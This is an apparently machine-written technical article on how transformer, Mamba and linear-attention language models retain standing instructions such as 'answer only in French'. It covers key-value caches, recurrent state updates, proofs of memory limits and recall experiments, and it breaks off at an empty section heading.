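# How recurrent, state-space and transformer language models hold on to instructions

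## Where each kind of model keeps an instruction

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. To use earlier text, it needs some kind of memory. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, keep a separate record of every earlier token. Fixed-state models, of which Mamba and RWKV are the best known, keep a fixed-size array of numbers and rewrite it at each token. This difference matters most for text that must keep affecting what the model writes long after the model has read it, such as a standing instruction.

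*Instruction maintenance* means keeping an instruction able to govern the output while the model reads or writes later text. For example, a developer might write "answer only in French" in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. The user then pastes in a 4,000-token email thread in English and asks for a summary. Nobody repeats or revokes the rule. When the model picks the first word of its reply, something in its memory has to make "Le" more likely than "The", and it has to keep the model writing in French in every later sentence.

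Models reply in the wrong language often enough that the problem has a name, language confusion, and a way to measure it. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) scores models by the share of replies in which every line is in the requested language, so a single English line fails the whole reply. In one of its two settings, the prompt is in English and explicitly asks for an answer in another language, much like the French case but without the email thread.

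### The transformer's record

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 numbers in the original design). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information from one token to another, while the rest of the layer processes each token separately.

In the scheme of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching, and the value is the content that a match passes on. For the token at position $t$ the output is

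$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

The dot product $q_t \cdot k_i$ is a number that is large when the query and key point the same way. $d$ is the number of entries in the key. Taking exponentials and dividing by their sum (the "softmax") turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The condition $i \le t$ stops a token from drawing on text that comes after it. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices.

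Old keys and values never change, so the model computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes how the cache fills. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and saves a key and a value for every token in every layer. For each new token, it then adds another key and value in each layer and compares the token's query with all the stored keys.

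Suppose a system prompt tells a transformer to reply in French, and 4,000 tokens of English follow. The word "French" gets a key and a value in each head of each layer, and these are unchanged when the model starts its reply, so the first token of the reply can reach them in one step. "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al.) points out that a self-attention layer connects any two positions directly, while in a recurrent layer the path between them grows with the number of tokens. The instruction may also reach the reply indirectly, because the English tokens could attend to it as the model read them, and their own keys and values in higher layers may carry traces of it.

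Keeping an instruction in the cache doesn't guarantee that it will affect the output. The attention weights add up to one, so if all 4,000-odd keys scored equally, "French" would get about 0.025% of the total. To get half the weight when 4,000 other keys score equally, its score has to exceed theirs by $\ln 4000$, or about 8.3. A trained head can produce a gap that large.

The record also stays complete only if nothing removes entries from it. Some serving systems drop cache entries to save memory, and *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that instructions then degrade at different rates. A few entries carry a disproportionate share of an instruction's meaning, and the rule for choosing what to drop can damage one instruction more than another. Sliding-window layers, which attend only to the most recent stretch of text, lose old entries by design. With a window of 4,096 tokens,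 the French instruction would only just stay within the window through the email thread, and the layers would lose direct access to it during the reply.

### The fixed-state layer's running memory

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) compares attention and recurrent models by how they compress context. Attention does not compress the context at all, which makes it both effective and inefficient. A recurrent model is efficient because its *recurrent state*, the array it carries from token to token, is finite, but the model is only as good as what that state retains. Its effectiveness therefore depends on the rule the layer uses to update the state.

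The simplest rule comes from attention itself. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential of $q \cdot k$ with a product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, in which a fixed function $\phi$ acts on query and key separately. The order of multiplication then becomes free. Instead of comparing the query with each key in turn, the layer can add up all the key-value products first and bring in the query last, and a running sum needs no list of past tokens. In the simplified notation that Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) use in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, which leaves out $\phi$ and the normalising denominator, the result is

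$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t = \sum_{i \le t}(q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

$S_t$ is the recurrent state, a grid of numbers with one row for each entry of the key and one column for each entry of the value. *Writing* means adding $k_t v_t^\top$, the grid of products of each key entry with each value entry. *Keeping* means carrying $S_{t-1}$ over into $S_t$, in this case unchanged. *Reading* means multiplying the state by a query, which returns a sum of all stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query.

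A toy example shows how the instruction can get lost even though the layer never erases anything. Let "French" go in under the key $(1, 0)$. A later English token goes in under $(0.6, 0.8)$, which partly overlaps. A query of $(1, 0)$ now returns the French value plus 0.6 of the English one. A few hundred more overlapping writes and the French part is still there at full strength, under a heap of other material. This is *interference*. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, observed that clean reading requires keys at right angles to one another, and a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ of those. (Real keys are learned and carry no such tidy labels.)

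One remedy is to let old content shrink:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

The layer computes the *decay* factor $\alpha_t$, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current token. Decay helps clear unneeded information, but Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks* that it shrinks every stored association by the same ratio. The instruction therefore fades along with the unneeded information. A constant factor of 0.999 would leave under 2% of the instruction after 4,000 tokens.

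Schlag and colleagues proposed a more targeted remedy, the delta rule. Before writing, the layer looks up what the state currently returns for the new key, $\bar v_t = S_{t-1}^\top k_t$, and then writes only the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t (v_t - \bar v_t)^\top$$

The factor $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, is the write strength. With keys of length one, $\beta_t = 1$ replaces the old value completely and $\beta_t = 0$ leaves the state unchanged. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes that if the state already returns the right value for a key, writing it again changes nothing, whereas the purely additive rule would add a second copy.

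If the user later wrote "answer in German" and the layer gave that instruction the same key, the delta rule would replace French with German, while plain linear attention would return a mixture of both. A write under a key at right angles to the original would leave the French instruction unchanged, but a write under a partly overlapping key would only partly erase it. In the toy example, after a full-strength delta write under $(0.6, 0.8)$, that key returns exactly the English value, but a query of $(1, 0)$ returns 0.64 times the French value plus 0.6 times the English value.

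Yang and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet layer applies both remedies. It first multiplies the old state by the decay factor $\alpha_t$, then applies the delta-rule correction to what is left. When the subject changes, the layer can wipe the state by pushing $\alpha_t$ towards 0. It can also hold $\alpha_t$ near 1 and edit one association at a time. Kimi Delta Attention, a close relative, gives each dimension of the key its own decay factor.

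Mamba reached a similar place from control theory. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update in Mamba's first two versions as

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$$

and the output $y_t$ as the product of $C_t^\top$ and the updated state. Here $h_t$ is the recurrent state and $x_t$ is the input, one number out of the token's vector; the layer runs many copies of the equation in parallel. $B_t$ sets where in the state the input goes and $C_t$ sets what the layer reads out, so $B$, $x$ and $C$ play the parts of key, value and query. $A$ is negative and does not depend on the token, which keeps $e^{\Delta_t A}$ between 0 and 1. That factor is the decay.

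$\Delta_t$ is the *selection gate*, a positive number that the layer computes from the current token. It appears twice in the equation and so does two jobs. With $A = -1$, a gate of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and barely writes the token. A gate of 3 keeps 5% and writes the token heavily. Gu and Dao proved that in the simplest one-dimensional case the whole update reduces to

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

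with $g_t$ between 0 and 1, so that whatever share the new token gains, the old content loses. The full layer is less rigid, since $B_t$ can also scale a write and values of $A$ near zero soften the decay. But strong writing and strong forgetting still tend to go together, where Gated DeltaNet has separate controls for them.

Ideally, the gate would open on "answer only in French" and stay nearly shut for the next 4,000 tokens. But the model also has to take in the email thread, so it can't shut every gate. Mamba-2 has a separate gate for each head, so some heads could hold the instruction while others process the emails.

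Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) stress in *Beyond State Capacity* that the layer computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ only from the current token's vector. The gate therefore does not use the state it controls. An instruction can affect what a layer keeps only if earlier layers have already mixed it into the vectors of the incoming tokens.

Selection can work very well in small tests. Gu and Dao trained models to copy out certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A model with fixed update parameters got 18.3% right, and swapping in the selective layer raised that to 97.0%. In another test, a two-layer Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens learned to recall which token had followed a given one, and it still did this perfectly on sequences of about a million tokens. The vocabulary had only 16 tokens and the model trained on nothing else, so the result is evidence that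 a fixed-size state can carry one short item a very long way, but it doesn't show whether ordinary language training teaches a model to carry an instruction such as "answer only in French".

Mamba-3 keeps the same pattern of decay, write and read. Each write combines the current token's input with the previous token's. The state can rotate as well as shrink, and this rotation lets the model track things like the parity of a string of bits.

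At any given moment, a Mamba model holds content both in its recurrent state and in its residual stream, the vector for each token that moves up through the layers. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted readouts to both places and tried to recover concepts that the model must use on the way to an answer. In Mamba-2, the readout from the state alone beat two kinds of residual-stream readout on all six families of tasks. The residual stream also starts afresh with every token, and a short convolution covers only the last few tokens, so only the recurrent state carries content from the system prompt to the summary.

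### How large the two memories are

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sizes for single layers of comparable 7-billion-parameter models, at two bytes per number. The right-hand column shows these figures scaled down to the French case.

| Layer | At about 32,000 tokens | At 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention, 32 heads | 512 MiB | 62.5 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 key-value heads | 128 MiB | 15.6 MiB |
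| Grouped-query attention, 4,096-token window | 16 MiB | 15.6 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet, 30 heads | 1.05 MiB | 1.05 MiB |

Grouped-query attention saves space by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values, but its storage still grows with the text. The Gated DeltaNet layer holds 30 grids of 96 by 192 numbers whatever the length, about as much storage as the multi-head layer uses for 67 tokens. A four-word instruction would fit easily in that space, but the 4,000 tokens of email have to go through it too, and the layer must select what to keep as each token arrives, before the user's question arrives. Both proofs and experiments have addressed how many separate items such a state can hold.

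A hybrid model combines fixed-state layers with a smaller number of full-attention layers, so it keeps the French instruction in both kinds of memory. Olmo Hybrid, for example, has one attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers. *SINKSTATE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3 Ultra and GLM-5.3-Flash among the leading hybrid models.

### Repeating, finding and obeying

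If the summary comes back in English, we can't tell from the reply alone what went wrong. Much confusion comes from testing one ability and drawing conclusions about another.

Repeating an instruction means stating its content when asked, for example, "What language were you told to use?" Finding a fact means producing a detail of the text from a cue, such as the date of a meeting in the emails. Researchers often test this as *associative recall*, where a key from earlier in the text reappears and the model has to supply the value that went with it. Obeying an instruction means producing output that fits the rule while doing another task. The question supplies a cue in the first two tasks, but when a model has to obey, a request such as "Summarise this thread" contains nothing that resembles "French", so the model has to apply the rule without being prompted to look for it.

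Cues make a large difference even in retrieving facts. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the answers inside documents so that a model could not rely on what it had learned in training. A model with Kimi Delta Attention gave the altered answer 14.4% of the time when asked the original question, but 60.3% of the time when given the four words that came just before the answer in the document. The softmax-attention model went from 16.4% to 73.8%. Both models had clearly kept many answers that they did not give when asked the question, so a model that cannot repeat its instruction under one wording of the request may still hold it.

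The most important distinction here is between two kinds of failure. *Forgetting* means that the instruction can no longer be recovered from the model's memory. *Instruction neglect* means that it can still be recovered or repeated, but the output does not follow it. The practical test is whether the model can still repeat the instruction it failed to follow.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, turned this into a procedure. They gave a model a standing rule, continued the conversation for several turns without mentioning it again, and then made two copies of the history. In one copy, they made the next ordinary request and checked the reply against the rule. In the other, they asked the model to state the rule. Because the question about the rule never appears in the first copy, it can't remind the model of the rule there.

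Zhu and Yuan counted 79 failures in 875 trials across seven commercial models. In 70 of them (88.6%), the model could still state the rule. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures, but the share is similar without it (27 of 32). The figure probably overstates neglect somewhat, because a reply also counted as a failure if it followed the rule but got the request itself wrong. Zhu and Yuan did not compare architectures, so their result doesn't show what share of a purely recurrent model's failures would be neglect. It does show that neglect is common in deployed systems and that a test of recall alone would have missed most of these failures.

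An experiment in *Who is In Charge?* (2025) provides an extreme example of the problem. The model was instructed to use only French in the system prompt and only English in the user's message. Without intervention, it wrote a long blog post in French. When the researchers steered its internal activations, it wrote in English instead but included the statement "I can only respond in French". Unlike the email thread, though, this experiment involved a direct conflict between two instructions.

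If a transformer with its full cache is asked for a summary in French but writes one in English, it has failed to use the instruction, because the keys and values for "French" are still in the cache. If a fixed-state model makes the same mistake, the gate may never have written the instruction strongly into the state, decay or interference may have made it unrecoverable, or the state may still hold it and the model may have failed to use it.

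Repeating the instruction won't show whether a model has lost it or still holds it but fails to follow it. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that compliance with formatting rules fell by 2–21% when models had a second task to do at the same time, and returned to 90–100% with a more prominent version of the instruction and a reminder at the end. The rule had been in the same prompt all along. In a fixed-state model, a reminder would also write the instruction into the state again, so it would fix either problem. The better test is to copy the recurrent state just before the reply, which takes about a megabyte per layer, and prompt the model from that copy to name the language it is supposed to use.

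## How much a fixed-size state can hold

A fixed-state model may forget an instruction because its recurrent state has no room for it. A computer stores the state as a fixed number of bits, so the state can hold only a limited amount of information. The proofs about this limit mostly concern harder tasks than remembering "answer only in French", such as repeating a whole text word for word or producing any item from it on request.

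### The copying limit

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved the limit for copying in *Repeat After Me* (2024). The model reads a string of $n$ random tokens, then a marker that means "copy", and must reproduce the string without a mistake. If each token can take $D$ values, there are $D^n$ equally likely strings.

A state with $b$ bits in total across all layers can take at most $2^b$ values.

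The proof assumes that the model always picks its most probable token, so once the model has read the copy marker, its state determines everything it writes. The state determines the next token, which then updates the state. If two strings leave the model in the same state, it will write the same output for both, and that output can be a correct copy of at most one of them.

Each value of the state therefore gives at most one correct copy. At most $2^b$ of the $D^n$ strings can come out right, so

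$$P(\text{error}) \ge 1 - \frac{2^b}{D^n}$$

For example, a state of 10 bits can take 1,024 values. There are 4,096 strings of 12 binary digits, so the model can copy at most a quarter of them. With 20 digits, it can copy fewer than one in a thousand. In general, the model fails more than half the time once $b$ drops below $n\log_2 D - 1$, so the state has to grow in proportion to the length of the text.

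The proof holds for any update rule, any number of parameters and any computing time per token, so the bound applies to Mamba, RWKV, Gated DeltaNet and any later design with a fixed-size state. However, the proof assumes that the strings are random. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so a good encoding of it takes fewer bits.

### How a transformer copies

Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies long random strings. At each step, it searches the original string for the last few tokens it wrote and outputs the token that follows them.

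The first layer collects the $m$ tokens that precede each position. Its heads average over the last token, the last two, the last three and so on, and the layer recovers individual tokens by subtraction: twice the average of the last two tokens, minus the last one, gives the one before it. The layer turns each run of $m$ tokens into a key and uses the token that follows the run as the value. During generation, the query encodes the last $m$ tokens written. In the second layer, the attention score is highest where the key matches the query exactly, so the layer outputs the token that came next in the original. The opening tokens have no full run before them, so the construction finds them by position.

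This method can fail only if the same run of $m$ tokens occurs twice in the string. For random strings, the probability of such a repeat is less than $n^2/D^m$. For 1,000 random letters, this bound is 8.4% with $m=5$ and 0.3% with $m=6$. Matching two more letters allows a string 26 times as long with the same error bound.

The number of heads in the first layer grows with $m$, so the length that the transformer can copy grows exponentially with the number of heads. When Jelassi and colleagues write that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of "exponential length", they mean exponential in the size of the network. The key-value cache still grows in proportion to the text, and the copying limit means that no model could do much better.

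### What trained models do

A proof that some transformer can copy doesn't show that training would produce one, so Jelassi and colleagues tested this by experiment. They trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM (an older recurrent design) of about 40 million, to copy random strings of letters. With strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model, and the LSTM did not learn the task at all.

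They also trained models on strings of up to 50 letters until all of them copied perfectly, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training. A transformer with the position scheme from the proof was still almost perfect at 1,000 letters. It also seemed to copy the way the proof describes. When the researchers planted a repeated run of letters in the string, accuracy dropped only when the run was five letters or longer.

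Mamba's state had far more room than the copying task required, so the copying limit does not explain the model's collapse. The best Mamba model had 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and a state dimension of 32. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, give the size of a Mamba layer's state as twice the width times the state dimension. Each layer's state therefore held 65,536 numbers, or about a million bits at 16 bits per number. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, or 0.13% of that. Training had not taught the model a way of using its state that carried over to longer strings.

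Jelassi and colleagues then tested pretrained language models, comparing Pythia transformers with Mamba models at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting it. In one test, the prompt contained two copies of a passage of web text and the first word of a third copy, which the model had to complete. The smallest Pythia did far better than the largest Mamba, even though the larger Mamba models had a large enough state to store the passage.

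Shuffling the words made the task harder for both model families, but it hurt Mamba more, and even the largest Mamba got none of the 300-token strings right. This is consistent with a limit on how much the state can hold, since shuffled text is harder to compress. But shuffling also prevents a model from guessing the next word from grammar and meaning, so a model that had relied partly on such guesses would show the same drop.

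A phone-book test came closer to everyday use. The prompt contained a list of names and numbers, two worked examples and a request for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, the 410-million-parameter Pythia was more accurate than the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. On questions about a paragraph of text, the 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba did about equally well with short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as paragraphs got longer.

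Later work has found the same pattern in other recurrent designs. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) reports that one recurrent model's copying accuracy fell from over 90% to under 30% as the number of tokens to copy increased. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that a linear-attention model did not reliably learn to copy from standard language training but could reproduce long passages accurately after fine-tuning on copying. Fine-tuning does not enlarge the state, so much of the gap must come from training.

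### Retrieving one item

To copy a text, a model must store all of it. Producing only one item from the text does not take much less memory if the question comes after the text. Arora and colleagues proved this with a standard argument about two people, Alice and Bob.

Alice has a list of $N$ random bits. Bob wants to know the bit at one position, but Alice doesn't know which position. She can send him only one message. A known result is that Bob can't reliably get his answer unless the message's length grows in proportion to $N$.

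Suppose that a recurrent model can do associative recall over $N$ pairs. Alice feeds her list into the model as pairs of position and bit, and sends Bob the resulting state. Bob loads the state into his copy of the model, enters his position as the query and reads off the answer. The state serves as the message, so its size must also grow in proportion to $N$.

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, applied similar reasoning to four tasks: finding the token at a given position, associative recall, completing a short phrase from earlier in the text, and checking whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. A transformer of constant size can do all four, but a recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than the text can do none of them on long enough texts. Wen and colleagues stress that recurrent models can still retrieve from their context, but only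 up to a length proportional to the size of the state.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes recurrent models more powerful. Under a mild but unproved assumption from complexity theory, a recurrent model of constant size can solve some problems with chain of thought that it can't solve without it, because every token it writes gives it another round of computation.

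Chain of thought doesn't make up for missing memory, though. However long Bob lets his copy of the model write, it has only Alice's state and his query to work from. If the state no longer contains the bit he wants, the model can't recover it by reasoning.

The limit also affects tasks that don't look like retrieval. Wen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a network of nodes is a tree, meaning that it is connected and has no loops. Alice links each of her nodes to one of two hubs, depending on whether its bit is 0 or 1. Bob then adds a link between two neighbouring nodes, which joins the two halves into a tree if the nodes belong to different hubs and closes a loop if they share one. The answer shows whether two of Alice's bits differ, and since Bob could have picked any neighbouring pair, the model has to remember all of them.

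Written reasoning adds memory to a transformer because each new token stays in the context, where the model can attend to it later. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) contrasts this with a transformer that runs the same block repeatedly on a small, fixed set of memory slots. More repetitions give that model more computation but no more memory. A fixed-state model that writes out its reasoning has a similar limit, since the new tokens have to share the state with everything already in it.

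Access to the original text closes the gap. Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent model with a small state can do all of these tasks if it can search the earlier text with regular expressions, a standard language for describing text patterns, or if it has a single transformer layer added at the end. With chain of thought, either addition lets the model solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Both additions reintroduce a memory that grows with the text, either as the text itself or as a cache.

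A weaker kind of search isn't enough. For example, if the model can only look up which token follows a given token, and every second token in the text is the same filler, the search nearly always returns the filler and gives no information about the rest. For the French instruction, the equivalent of a good search would be a tool that reopens the system prompt. The model would no longer have to hold the instruction, but it would still have to remember that there is something to look up.

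Wen and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. They trained Mamba models and transformers with 0.5 to 2 million parameters on the tree task, using graphs of 16, 32 and 64 nodes. Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew when it used chain of thought alone, but all the models were nearly perfect with retrieval.

In a test on real text, the researchers compared a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters to a Mamba model and a hybrid model of about the same size, both of which other researchers had derived from the transformer. They chose 350 questions that all three models answered correctly when given only the two relevant paragraphs, then added up to six irrelevant ones. When the paragraphs were in random order, the irrelevant ones hurt Mamba most, while the hybrid, which has only four attention layers, did much better. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, all three models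 stayed stable.

The extra length was therefore harmless in itself, and problems arose when other text could follow the relevant facts, as it does with a system prompt. But a model can recognise "answer only in French" as an instruction when it first reads it, whereas nothing marks a relevant paragraph as important at that point.

### Larger states recall more

The proofs give the minimum memory any model needs. Arora and colleagues measured how recall depends on state size in trained models. They tested six designs and varied the state size within each, mostly by changing the model's width or state dimension. The task was associative recall with several queries. The models trained on sequences of 256 tokens with 4 to 64 key-value pairs, and the test sequences had 1,024 tokens and up to 256 pairs.

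Within each design, a larger state almost always meant better recall. But recall also varied widely between designs with the same state size. Among the existing designs, Mamba made the best use of limited memory, while H3 and Hyena, two earlier designs built on convolutions, did much worse. Recall therefore depends on how a layer writes and reads its state as well as on the state's size.

Zhang found a similar pattern on a smaller scale, using linear attention with a decay gate. To reach 90% accuracy, the model needed a median state dimension of 8 for 8 pairs, 32 for 16 pairs and 64 for 24 pairs. The dimension needed varied by a factor of four across five training runs of the same set-up, so it depends a good deal on chance in training.

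Arora and colleagues also built a model, Based, which combines linear attention with ordinary attention over a short sliding window, typically of 64 tokens. Changing the window size or the linear-attention features adjusts the tradeoff between memory use and recall. The table compares Based with a transformer and a Mamba model, all with about 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each token, so lower is better.

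| Model | Perplexity on the Pile | Facts from medical-device documents (% correct) | Facts from web pages (% correct) | Questions on a passage (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 73.2 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Based | 7.43 | 24.4 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 12.9 | 25.9 | 28.2 |

The three models predicted text almost equally well and scored within one percentage point of each other on common-sense questions with short prompts. But the transformer found more than five times as many facts as Mamba in the medical-device documents, which came in chunks of 1,920 tokens, less than half the length of the email thread in the French example. A developer who looked only at overall prediction quality would miss this difference. Ten billion tokens is a small amount of training, so the scores are better evidence of a gap between the designs than of what a fully trained Mamba can do.

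### A 100-token instruction in bits

A fairly detailed instruction might be 100 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000, specifying each token takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so any instruction of that length fits in about 1,560 bits. Ordinary text needs fewer because much of it is predictable. The transformer's perplexity of 7.26 corresponds to $\log_2 7.26 \approx 2.86$ bits per token, so the instruction would take about 286 bits if the model could encode it that well.

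In the 160-million-parameter Mamba from the copying experiments, the state of one layer consists of 65,536 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 1,048,576 raw bits.

| Text | Bits, any tokens | Share of the layer's raw bits | Bits, ordinary text | Share of the layer's raw bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, 100 tokens | 1,560 | 0.15% | 286 | 0.03% |
| Email thread, 4,000 tokens | 62,400 | 6% | 11,400 | 1.1% |
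| Long document, 100,000 tokens | 1.56 million | 149% | 286,000 | 27% |

The raw bit count is an upper limit, and usable capacity is lower. To reach the limit, every possible pattern of the 65,536 numbers would have to stand for a different text, and the model would have to tell apart patterns that differ only in the last bit of one number. In a real layer, interference and rounding blur such small differences.

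*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) derives a similar ceiling for key-value pairs, since $n$ pairs with values from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens need about $n\log_2 V$ bits. In Zhou's tests of five designs, recall stayed below this limit. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that trained linear-attention layers recall about one pair for every 32 to 36 numbers in the state. If the Mamba layer did as well, it could hold roughly 1,800 pairs, which is far below the ceiling but still ample for 100 tokens, and the model has another 23 layers.

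Obeying an instruction can take even less memory than storing its wording. To reply in the right language, the model only has to store which language to use. With 100 languages to choose from, that takes under 7 bits. A rule that is either on or off, such as "don't use bullet points", takes one bit.

The proofs limit how much information a state can hold at once but not how long the state can keep it, so none of them rules out keeping a short instruction indefinitely. An update rule could write the first 100 tokens into a reserved part of the state and never change that part again. This would satisfy every bound above and leave more than 99% of the layer's raw bits for the emails.

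The limits do matter for some instructions. If a company puts a 100,000-token handbook in the system prompt, the instruction is itself a long document. The limits also matter when the model can't tell while reading which passage it will need. If a user pastes in an email thread and only then writes "follow the formatting rules in the second email", the model would need to have kept the details of every email. The order of the prompt therefore changes how much memory the task needs.

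Other instructions are short but depend on a lot of text. Suppose the rule is "don't mention anyone who declined the invitation", and the thread contains 200 replies. The rule takes up almost no space, but following it means remembering who declined. A model that has lost some of those names will break the rule even though it can still repeat it word for word. An evaluator who only asks for the rule would classify this as instruction neglect, although the model has forgotten part of the document. The evaluator would also have to ask who declined to tell the two apart.

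A model with enough memory may also fail to learn to use it. In another of Zhang's experiments, a model had to follow a chain of pointers from cell to cell and report where the chain ended. It had one memory slot for one chain, which was enough in principle. The model learned the task well in six of the ten training runs and did badly in the other four, although its design and amount of memory were the same in all ten.

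## Why trained recurrent models recall less than their state allows

Language models with a fixed-size state start to make recall errors long before the text is too large to fit in the state. One possible reason is that the state can hold much less usable information than its number of bits suggests. The design of the layer may also make stored items hard to read back, or the model may not learn to store and read items well in ordinary training. Experiments since 2024 have partly distinguished between these explanations.

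### The comparison at 8 billion parameters

Early comparisons mostly used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, so larger models might not have had the same weakness. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, tested this with a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model of about 8 billion parameters each. They trained all three on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, in sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. They also trained a transformer and a Mamba-2 model on 3.5 trillion tokens.

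The models trained on 1.1 trillion tokens scored about the same on five tests of common sense and everyday knowledge with short prompts. The transformer averaged 67.9%, Mamba 68.1% and Mamba-2 68.6%. With 3.5 trillion training tokens, Mamba-2 averaged 70.6% and the transformer 68.1%.

Results differed on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer got 46.3% right when the prompt included five worked examples. Mamba got 28.0% and Mamba-2 got 29.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers then removed the lettered options from the prompt and compared how probable each model found the full text of each answer. All three models scored between 38% and 39.3%. The Mamba models had stored about as much of the tested knowledge as the transformer, but they had trouble connecting an answer to its letter. After training on 3.5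 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 was only 1.4 points behind the transformer on the standard version with lettered options.

On the phone-book test, the transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, while both Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500. More training did not help, as Mamba-2 still made mistakes at that length after 3.5 trillion tokens. The wrong numbers usually shared several digits with the right ones, in the same places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". With a query-first prompt, which named the person before the phone book began, the Mamba models did better but still failed on phone books shorter than 4,096 tokens, although they could in principle have ignored all the other entries.

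Limited state size is unlikely to explain these mistakes. The Mamba-2 model has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so any 500-token text fits in about 9,000 bits. Each of its 56 layers has a state of about a million numbers, or more than 100 for each of those bits. Waleffe and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on phone books would improve the scores, but did not try it.

### Which words the models fail to predict

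Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for the same weakness in ordinary text. They trained five models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages. The models had the same overall structure and differed mainly in the layer that moves information between tokens. One used softmax attention, as standard transformers do, and the other four used forms of linear attention. Of these four, Gated Linear Attention has decay, DeltaNet has the delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention have both. None was a Mamba model, though Mamba-2 updates its state in much the same way as Gated Linear Attention.

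The researchers measured each model's loss on 16 million tokens of new text. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. A loss 0.5 nats higher means the model gave the right token about 40% less probability.

They then picked out the tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the same text. Suppose an email thread mentions "Okonkwo Logistics" near the top. When "Okonkwo" appears again, a model that remembers the first mention can predict "Logistics". A pair counted as rare if it occurred at most 1,250 times in 10 billion tokens, so that the model was unlikely to know it from training. Only 1.7% of tokens met these conditions.

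On the repeated rare pairs, the linear-attention models were 0.12 to 0.22 nats worse than the softmax model, but on all other tokens they were within 0.04 nats of it. The gap on the rare pairs was 0.07 to 0.15 nats when the pair had last appeared fewer than 512 tokens earlier, and 0.33 to 0.56 nats when it had last appeared at least 512 tokens earlier. At a gap of 0.56 nats, the linear model gave the right token 43% less probability than the softmax model did.

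The gap also depended on the token just before the one being recalled. For rare tokens that returned after at least 512 tokens, the linear models were 0.52 to 0.85 nats worse than softmax attention when the preceding token was the same as at the first mention, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats worse when it was different. Softmax attention therefore helps most when the text repeats an exact cue. A standing instruction usually has to work without one, so fixed-state models may be at less of a disadvantage there than recall tests suggest, but this experiment did not include any instructions.

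### How much one layer can recall

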